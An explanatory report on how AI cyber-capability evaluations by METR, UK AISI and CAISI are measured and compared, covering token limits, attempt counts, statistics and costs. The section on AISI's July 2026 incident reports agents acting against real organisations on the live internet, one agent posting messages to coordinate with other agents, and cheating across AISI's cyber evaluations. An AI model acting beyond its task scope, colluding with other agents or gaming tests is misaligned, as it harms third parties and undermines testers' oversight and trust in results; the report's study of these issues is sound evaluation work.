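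Models fail fewer tasks under METR's generous token limit, so its suite runs out of hard tasks sooner. In January 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 170 to 729 minutes). For Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, the estimate was about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who had joined METR by then, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for them are guesses. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on that suite.

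METR has since added harder tasks instead of holding models to a low token limit. On new tasks with answers that a program can check, Kinniment and colleagues estimated 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. The 27-hour figure is not directly comparable with AISI's 14 hours, which is an 80% horizon on cyber tasks for models released by April 2026. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons were the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours.

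## Can a result be compared with one from an earlier round?

Two rounds of tests are directly comparable only if the tester used the same tasks, token limit and test conditions in both, and ran enough attempts to rule out luck. AISI changed at least one of these in almost every round of cyber tests it published from late 2025 to December 2026. The models clearly improved a great deal over that period, but some of the jumps in the figures come partly from changes to the tests. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, but this well-known jump could be luck.

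### The breaks in AISI's series

The public series starts with AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Since then, AISI has mostly reported on one model or a few at a time.

| Date | What AISI tested | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Seven models on two cyber ranges | Limits of up to 100 million tokens |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first version | Number of attempts and token limits differ within the charts; new estimate of the human time for The Last Ones |
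| April–May 2026 | GPT-5.5; Mythos Preview, newer version | A different model under the same name |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 of the suite's 96 capture-the-flag tasks |
| After 28 July 2026 | (Security incident) | Internet access on ranges no longer the default |
| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | A harder range with no planted way in |
| 8 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 | Three new ranges |

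AISI disclosed most of these changes, often in a caption or footnote, so a chart made from only the headline percentages will leave them out.

### Attempts and token limits within one set of charts

In the April 2026 charts, capture-the-flag results on the two easier levels average ten attempts per task for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five from GPT-5 onwards. Halving the number of attempts makes an average success rate noisier but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. These two levels have 43 tasks in the version of the suite that AISI used in July. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at each task, its average would have a standard error from chance of 2.4 percentage points with ten attempts per task and 3.4 with five. Neither error would noticeably change a trend that rises by tens of points.

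The change would matter more for a chart of tasks solved at least once. A model with a 20% chance on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts, but only a 67% chance in five. Such a chart would make the newer models look worse than they are.

For the two harder levels, AISI gives results only for models released since August 2025, all with five attempts of up to 50 million tokens, so those results can be compared with each other. If older results with a lower limit are added to the chart, part of the apparent improvement will come from the extra tokens. AISI encourages this comparison in its own summary by noting that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025 and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The older models presumably had far fewer tokens. The effect on this comparison is probably modest, since older models made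 less use of additional tokens, but a few of them might have solved an expert task with 50 million.

The split in token limits also distorts comparisons between difficulty levels. A model could use 20 times as many tokens on a practitioner task as on an apprentice one, so its success rate falls less steeply with difficulty than it would under a single limit.

In the chart for The Last Ones, the averages for four models are based on fewer attempts beyond 10 million tokens. The number falls from 15 to five for three of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, and from ten to five for GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI marks the change with a dashed line.

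Suppose 15 attempts average 9 steps at 10 million tokens, but the five with the higher limit average 11 at that point. The plotted line would jump by two steps even though no attempt had made progress. A jump of this size could easily happen by chance. If attempts typically differ from their average by four steps (the standard deviation), the average of a random five will typically differ from the average of all 15 by about 1.5 steps.

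The shaded band around each line also changes, because it runs from the worst attempt to the best and a larger group of attempts is more likely to include an extreme result. If results follow a bell curve, the band is about 50% wider with 15 attempts than with five. The band can therefore narrow at the dashed line even if the model is no more consistent.

To measure what the tokens beyond 10 million added, a reader needs to compare the results of the same five attempts at 10 million tokens and beyond. The other ten attempts still help estimate the model's level at 10 million. By July, AISI's chart showed averages of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, including for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so AISI had apparently run the older models again.

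### Changes to the tasks and the human times

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of the 96 tasks in its capture-the-flag suite to allow historical comparisons. Comparing scores from a growing suite can make newer models seem no better than older ones, or even worse. For example, a model that succeeds on 70% of attempts at the 70 older tasks and 30% at 26 harder new ones would score 59% overall. It would appear worse than a predecessor that scored 62% on the older tasks alone, despite doing better on those tasks.

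The overall average on the fixed set can also hide a large gain on expert tasks, where governments most need to see one. The set contains 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little cybersecurity experience, 25 apprentice tasks, 19 practitioner tasks and only eight expert ones. A rise from 0% to 73% on the expert tasks would therefore add about 8 points to the overall average, which could be mistaken for ordinary progress.

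AISI has also revised its estimate of how long a human expert would need to complete The Last Ones. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours in its abstract. AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview gives 20 hours, though the range still has 32 steps, and NIST also gave roughly 20 in July. The new estimate doesn't change how many steps a model completed or how often it finished. But anyone who converts those results into hours of expert work would credit the same finished attempt with 43% more hours. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, that increase equals about two and a half months of progress. AISI's own trend is unaffected because AISI doesn't use its ranges to calculate time horizons.

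### Two versions of Mythos Preview

After its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. Both versions have the same public name. The earlier version never finished Cooling Tower, AISI's range with an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The newer one was the first model to finish that range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version.

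AISI pointed out the switch in versions and added that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do. A trend chart now has two possible values for "Mythos Preview, April 2026". Plotting the higher one at the original announcement date would make progress up to April look faster than it was. The chart needs the date of the version AISI tested, which can't be determined from the name alone.

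A published result can also change when the model's name and the number of attempts stay the same. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's original finding that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI's post in May gives three of ten, and that one additional success raises the rate from 20% to 30%. The post doesn't explain the difference, but AISI may have rerun an attempt or corrected a score.

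### Could three and then six be luck?

Ten attempts leave wide confidence intervals around both success rates. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is calculated from the observed rate p in n attempts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Model on The Last Ones | Finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
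| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |

The first two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so a single success rate, such as 45%, would fit both results. But overlap is a crude test, because two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the results is unlikely to be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test addresses the question directly. The two versions finished nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, those nine successes would be divided between them at random. The chance of exactly three for the first version and six for the newer one is

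C(10, 3) × C(10, 6) / C(20, 9) = 15%.

Adding the probabilities of all divisions at least as uneven, in either direction, gives p = 0.37, so two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

Ten attempts with each version are too few to reliably detect even a large improvement, so one version may be better even if the test finds no significant difference. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need more than 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

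The Cooling Tower results provide some of the missing evidence. AISI doesn't say how many attempts the first version made on that range. If it was also ten, a test that compares the versions separately on each range and then combines the results gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer version is therefore probably better, as AISI says, but the size of the improvement is far less certain, and "twice as good" is only one of many possibilities.

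### What the step counts add

Step counts add some evidence because they also measure progress in unfinished attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps overall and about 18 in its seven unfinished attempts. Even if those seven had all stopped at the same step, the gap between them and the finished attempts would give the overall average a 95% interval of about 17 to 27 steps. That is about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about 25 for the success rate.

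Step counts might settle the question about the two versions, depending on where the newer one's four unfinished attempts ended. If they also stopped at around step 18, its average would be about 26, and a difference of four steps could still easily be luck. If they all reached step 30, its average would be 31, and luck would be a poor explanation. An average alone can't show whether a model gets past one obstacle more often or gets further every time, so the final step of each attempt would be the most useful figure for testers to publish.

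The steps also require very different amounts of work. In AISI's range paper, the best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, which corresponded to about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then thought an expert would need. On that estimate, an expert would average about 16 minutes on each of those 22 steps and about 48 minutes on each of the other ten. A rise from 12 steps to 22 looks the same on the chart as a rise from 22 to 32, but the second represents far more expert work. The step average is therefore a poor measure of the speed of progress, though it is a good way to tell two models apart.

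### Test conditions after the July 2026 incident

Until the summer of 2026, AISI normally gave agents open internet access on its cyber ranges so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. In 10 of 122 attempts at a cyber challenge, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found no resulting harm, but it ended all the runs, began building tighter network controls into its ranges, and now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

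AISI's other evaluations already had such controls, so the break should affect range results much more than capture-the-flag results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) both report that the December range tests ran offline.

An agent without internet access can't download a missing tool, read online documentation or look up an answer. The same model would probably do somewhat worse offline, so a rise in scores after internet access was removed is likely to understate the improvement, while a fall could come from the loss of access. To measure the effect, AISI would have to run one model on the same range with and without internet access.

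Two other changes complicate the picture:

- AISI is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. A blocked attempt might count as a failure, or AISI might leave it out, and the choice would affect the success rate.
- It is also adding checks that each task has a solution by the intended route. In some of the July attempts, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the task. Removing faults like this should raise scores.

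The incident also makes the usual statistical calculations less reliable, because they assume that attempts are independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Ten attempts that share information provide less evidence than ten independent ones, so a Wilson interval understates the uncertainty. There is no sign that this happened in the Mythos Preview tests, but AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

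Cheating can also make results from different rounds hard to compare. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If it strictly removes successes achieved by cheating from new rounds but leaves them in old ones, the trend will look flatter than it should.

AISI also lost a chance to link its old and new tests. The 122 attempts were part of an exercise that ran seven models on both an existing range and a new one. Running the same models on both can show how much harder the new range is. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 78 of the attempts, and the other five models for 44. Because the internet was on and some prompts were faulty, any scores from that exercise would be a weak guide to the later offline tests.

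### The harder ranges of December 2026

Zero Energy and The Last Ones differ in difficulty and also test partly different skills. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in each of the earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, but planted none in Zero Energy. To do well on Zero Energy, a model has to discover a way in that the designers didn't know about.

A week after the first Zero Energy results, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new ranges. One, Doing Life, simulates a small company network that follows baseline security guidance and runs real-time antivirus software on every machine. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the number of finishes.

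| Published | Model | Range | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 2 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
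| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A plot of only Anthropic's models would rise from 30% to 60% in spring, then fall to 20% or zero because the ranges were harder, even though Mythos 5 is the latest model. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but says it can't precisely quantify the difference, so no simple correction would make the two sets of results comparable.

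Current results on Zero Energy will not be directly comparable with those from its next version. A misconfiguration gave the OpenAI models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. In the next version, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Results from outside the network will probably be lower than those in the table, but that drop would not by itself indicate a decline in ability. The failures of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are comparable with the OpenAI results only if those two models had the same extra access.

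The result of 11 successes in 11 attempts also depends on a scoring choice. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. AISI left it out, which seems right, but a tester who counted it as a failure would have reported a success rate of 92%.

The range reached its ceiling on first use, although it was supposed to stay challenging for some time. Even a perfect 12 of 12 has a 95% interval of 76% to 100%, and no later model can score higher. Time per solve separates the two Astra models where success rates can't. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Time and cost can extend a series for a while after the success rate reaches its maximum, as long as the tester keeps the set-up the same.

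### Ways to link the rounds

AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that results can be compared between rounds. This is the easiest remedy, but AISI also has to keep the tasks and the scaffold fixed, and tests at that limit can't show what newer models do with longer attempts. AISI found a sensible compromise in July, when it compared open-weight and closed models on 70 tasks at the old limit and then checked the comparison on all 96 tasks at 50 million tokens. Each open-weight model matched the same closed models both times.

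Rerunning old models under the new conditions is the most reliable way to compare rounds because it accounts for every change at once, including those nobody noticed. Mythos 5, then about six months old, served this purpose in December. Its failures on Zero Energy help show how demanding the range is, but a model that always fails shows only that a test is too hard for it, not by how much. The best models for comparing two tests succeed some of the time on both.

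Closed models are hard to compare across rounds because their developers can change or withdraw them. AISI notes that providers can't alter or retire open-weight models once they are in use, so a tester who saves a copy can run exactly the same model years later. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which finished in three of ten attempts, would be a good reference point for future changes to Doing Life.

Publishing whole curves lets a reader compare models at a number of tokens that both reached. AISI stopped GPT-4o at 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, where it averaged 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and 16 in the April evaluation, which allowed up to 100 million. A chart of final averages would show a rise of about 14 steps, but about six of those came with the extra tokens. The rise at the shared limit, about eight steps, is a fairer measure of how much the models improved,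 but it leaves out the later part of the attempt, where newer models have their largest advantage. Curves also don't correct for changes to the tasks, the internet access or the version of the model.

AISI also measures how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and this gap can be compared between rounds fairly well even when the tests change. Both groups face the same tasks in each round, so a change to the tests affects both and should largely cancel out. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. In December, on new and harder ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which came out four months earlier, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

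Chance can still affect the comparison. If one model finishes Doing Life in three of ten attempts and another in two of ten, they may be equally able, or one may be more than twice as likely to finish as the other.

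## Does the same token limit give a fair comparison between models?

An equal token limit fairly compares what models can do with the same number of tokens, but it can be a poor guide to what someone could do with a given amount of money. At July 2026 prices, $85 paid for one attempt of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 or about 71 such attempts with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. Government estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from 4 to 8 months. Most of that spread seems to come from the choice of models and tasks, and little from the token limits.

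### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the best US models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. It had tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains and combined the results using a method inspired by item response theory. Exam markers use this theory to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. CAISI's method treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

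If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model's odds of solving a task, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty therefore solves the task half the time. Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels δ, so the ratio of their odds is the same for every task.

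CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 more points mean three times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek therefore correspond to

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and 58% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time. The factor of 3 is probably rounded, because CAISI equates 400 points with ten times the odds in its July report on GLM-5.2, which would make the odds ratio about 14 to 1. Each score also has a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If those errors are independent, the odds ratio could be between about 10 and 16. This range doesn't account for the choice of token limit.

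The success rates on individual benchmarks look much closer than 12.5 to 1:

| Benchmark | Weighted-token limit | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1 million | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | 1 million | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | None given | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 500,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | None given | 96% | 91% | 90% |
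| FrontierScience | None given | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Three mathematics tests, averaged | None given | 98% | 94% | 96% |

On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about five times DeepSeek's. Averaging shrinks the ratio when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If a weaker model has odds of 10 to 1 on half the tasks and 1 to 10 on the other half, its average success rate is 50%. A model with 12.5 times the odds on every task would average 77%, and the odds implied by that average are only 3.4 times the weaker model's.

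CAISI ran only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used the scoring model to estimate DeepSeek's overall result of 32%.

### Attempts that run out of tokens

The formula has no term for tokens and allows only two outcomes, correct and incorrect. CAISI doesn't say how it scores an attempt that reaches the limit. A capture-the-flag attempt stopped without a flag probably counts as incorrect, just as if the model had given up. Stopping early may lower a PortBench score less, because PortBench gives credit for the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes, and a half-finished program can pass some of them.

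Suppose a model would solve a task half the time with ample tokens, but a fifth of those successes would come after the limit. Its measured success rate is then 40%, and its odds of success fall from 1 to 0.67. On a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds, the limit lowers the model's score by about 70 points.

If the limit reduced every model's odds by the same factor, the fitted difficulty of the tasks would rise by 70 points and the gaps between models would stay the same. The comparison is unfair only if the limit lowers some models' odds more than others'. If DeepSeek alone lost 70 points on every task, CAISI would overstate its lag by a little over a month, since the US frontier rose by about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real effect of the weighted-token limits is probably smaller, because they apply in only two of the five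 domains and CAISI weights all domains equally.

A tight limit might also have the opposite effect and hide more of GPT-5.5's capability than of DeepSeek's, because newer models tend to gain more from additional tokens. CAISI doesn't report how many of each model's attempts ended at the limit, a figure that would help show which effect was larger.

The benchmark results are mixed evidence. Two of DeepSeek's three largest deficits against Opus 4.6 are on tests with a weighted-token limit. But the deficit on ARC-AGI-2 is just as large, and CAISI reports no such limit for that test. On SWE-Bench Verified, which has the tightest limit, DeepSeek is only five points behind Opus 4.6.

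### DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's critics

DeepSeek's own results suggest that V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. Different token limits may explain some of the gap between DeepSeek's absolute scores and CAISI's. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be low, probably in part because of its limits, so they aren't directly comparable with a developer's figures. But a stricter limit for every model doesn't explain why V4 Pro ranks level with the newer US models in DeepSeek's results and well behind them in CAISI's.

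The choice of benchmarks is a better explanation. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro was roughly level with leading US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, and behind them on several that DeepSeek's report left out, including ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 CAISI used are not public, so developers have had less chance to train on them, deliberately or not.

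A similar dispute followed the release of GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) criticized the DeepSeek evaluation. It suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between US and Chinese models, while an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one.

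The suspicion about politics has some basis. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, NIST announced the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". But some results in the 2026 evaluation favour DeepSeek, especially on cost.

CAISI had already addressed part of the criticism in the evaluation. It committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have seen the results and then dropped the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did well. It also controlled the token limits and the scaffold. These steps are good answers to a charge of cherry-picking or unequal treatment, but they don't show that the suite is the right one. An index built from other tests could still show a steady gap even if neither tester made a mistake.

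CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That makes a serious configuration error unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so it provides little evidence about whether the scaffold and token limit suited DeepSeek on long agent tasks.

### Models that use tokens at different rates

The same limit allows less work from a model that writes more at each step. Willison, a programmer who writes a blog about AI, quotes Artificial Analysis figures for the average output per task on its Intelligence Index:

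| Open-weight model | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 43,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35,000 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24,000 |

If those rates carried over to a test that limited output tokens, GLM-5.2 would get through 56% as many tasks as MiniMax-M3 before reaching the limit. But GLM-5.2 also scores highest of these models on the index, so at least some of its extra output may be useful. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same text can use up more of one model's limit than another's.

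A 2025 joint exercise by government testers showed that little can be concluded from a model often running out of tokens. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the exercise, the third by the international network of institutes. Participants included Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The main aim was to learn how test settings affect results. The network published its results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

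For the cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench and Intercode. The standard set-up was ten attempts per task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They then changed one setting at a time.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, and Model F in only 19%. The limit still seems to have been fair to Model E, which solved almost nothing more when the testers doubled it to 5 million tokens. Both models had stopped making much progress before 1 million tokens. Model E kept working without getting closer to a solution, whereas Model F stopped early.

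Model E did better anyway, averaging about 10% on Cybench and 68% on Intercode, compared with 8% and 57% for Model F. The exercise has no results for Model F on Cybench at 5 million tokens, so it's unclear whether a higher limit would have changed the gap there. Both models were also weak by 2026 standards. UK AISI warned that more capable models might gain from a higher limit, and its later cyber results support this.

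Several other settings affected the two models differently:

- **Tools.** Removing the tool for running Python programs increased token use on Intercode about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, as the models looked for workarounds. A scaffold that suits one model badly can therefore make an equal token limit much tighter for that model.
- **Temperature.** Higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered the success rate of only one model. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, while UK AISI's summary says it was Model F.
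- **Faults in the test computers.** The models met such faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, but a model working around a fault uses up tokens on a problem that has nothing to do with the test.

Changing the prompt had no significant effect, and ten attempts gave little more certainty than five. Some attempts succeeded and others failed on about half of the 79 Intercode tasks (39 for Model E and 45 for Model F).

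The network recommended running quick trials on a few representative tasks to find good settings for each model, and setting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping. On this view, a fair comparison can use different settings for different models. CAISI partly follows this approach. It uses the same token limit and scaffold for every model, but uses the temperature and reasoning settings each developer recommends. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models in its July 2026 comparison, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

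### What the same money buys

In that comparison, AISI also used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range. The last two columns show what the money for one Opus 4.6 attempt would buy.

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $85 | Tokens for $85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | 1 | 100 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 1.8 | 185 million |
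| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | 71 | 7.1 billion |

On The Last Ones, DeepSeek got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, and apparently never finished. If it always gets stuck at the same step, 71 attempts are no better than one. But if it has a 2% chance of finishing on each attempt, 71 independent attempts would give it a 76% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts can't distinguish these cases, since a model with a 2% chance would fail all ten 82% of the time. A test may therefore be far too small to compare models at equal cost even if it is large enough to compare them at equal tokens.

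Someone with $85 could also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a post on the blog Dual Use, found that V4 Pro alone did not advance open-weight performance on the blog's security test, but did when combined with GLM-5.1. According to the post, benchmarks rarely capture such gains and so understate what open-weight models can do.

The figure of 71 attempts also depends heavily on the price list. In May, CAISI listed DeepSeek's price for cached input, the text that a model rereads, as $0.0145 per million tokens. At that price, 100 million tokens would cost $1.45 even if all of them were cached. AISI must have used lower prices or costed attempts that ended before the limit. For example, an attempt with 98 million cached tokens, 1.5 million new input tokens and 500,000 output tokens would cost nearly $6 at the May prices, so $85 would buy about 15 attempts rather than 71.

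AISI didn't use the developers' own services to run the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed too.

Cost per attempt also does not reflect how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. AISI compared costs on capture-the-flag tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

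DeepSeek was therefore about 45 times cheaper per solved task, compared with 71 times cheaper per 100 million tokens. One explanation is that it used around 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5 on these tasks. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer than Opus 4.6. Both token estimates are rough inferences, because the mix of new, cached and output tokens can differ between short tasks and long ones.

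The costs were much closer when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model that performed about as well as DeepSeek on public benchmarks without costing much more per token. Seven months earlier, NIST had reported that a US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at similar performance. Cost rankings can change within months because developers keep releasing models and changing prices.

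Both testers compare models only on tasks that both models solve, so their comparisons leave out the money spent on failures. Cost per success, which is the total cost divided by the number of successes, would include it.

CAISI's weighted-token limit works roughly like a spending limit, but reaching it costs more with some models than with others. The agent in the earlier example, which writes 500 tokens a turn, reaches one million weighted tokens after about 200 turns. At the May prices, and with all rereading billed as cached input, this would cost $3.77 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.63 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $3.77, DeepSeek could run for about 360 turns, if its context window could hold the history.

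The fairer comparison depends on the purpose. Giving models equal tokens suits a study of how they work and how efficient they are. Giving them equal money is more relevant to an official who asks what an attacker could do with $1,000. Even then, price matters less for someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers than for someone who pays for every token.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

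In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. NIST published the results a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due to become public. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their usual cyber tests.

On The Last Ones, each model had the same limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 made ten attempts.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Finished |
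|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The difference between one finish and seven is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). The difference between one and six could more easily be luck (p = 0.06). The step counts make the US lead more convincing.

Kimi K3's average combines one complete success with nine attempts that reached only about step 15 on average. NIST doesn't report how many of those nine ran out of tokens or were still making progress at the end, so readers can't rule out that Kimi K3 simply needed more tokens than its rivals. The exercise with Model E shows that counting the attempts stopped at the limit wouldn't be enough to answer this question. Answering it would take a few longer attempts or a plot of steps completed against tokens used.

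Comparing the models at equal cost could again give a different result. If Kimi K3's chance of finishing is 10%, it would need nine independent attempts to match the 60% chance of one attempt by a stronger model. Kimi K3 would then be the cheaper way to get a success if each attempt cost less than about a ninth as much as the stronger model's. But the 10% estimate comes from one success in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, so the break-even point is very uncertain.

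On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models, which the testers did not name, scored 76.2% on average, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). These US models reached the most severe outcome on the benchmark's scale in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

The ExploitBench scores differ from the ones CAISI had published two weeks earlier. In the earlier results, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, with an error of less than a point, and the best US score was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. Newer models could explain the higher US average but not the change in GLM-5.2's score, so the set-up or the scoring had probably changed.

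The testers also estimated an overall cyber score for Kimi K3 from ExploitBench alone, using CAISI's scoring model. The other models' scores drew on more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. The scoring model gives each AI model a single ability score for all tasks, so the estimate assumes that Kimi K3 is as good at other cyber work as at developing exploits. NIST gives the estimate a wider confidence interval for this reason, but the interval may not cover the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually strong or weak at exploit development.

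### How far open-weight models trail

Testers often express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. Lee and Barry (2026) made such an estimate for Epoch AI in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, using the group's index of cyber capability.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tasks | Limit per attempt | Measure | Gap |
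|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | Up to 1 million weighted tokens on agent tasks | Odds of solving a task | 8 months |
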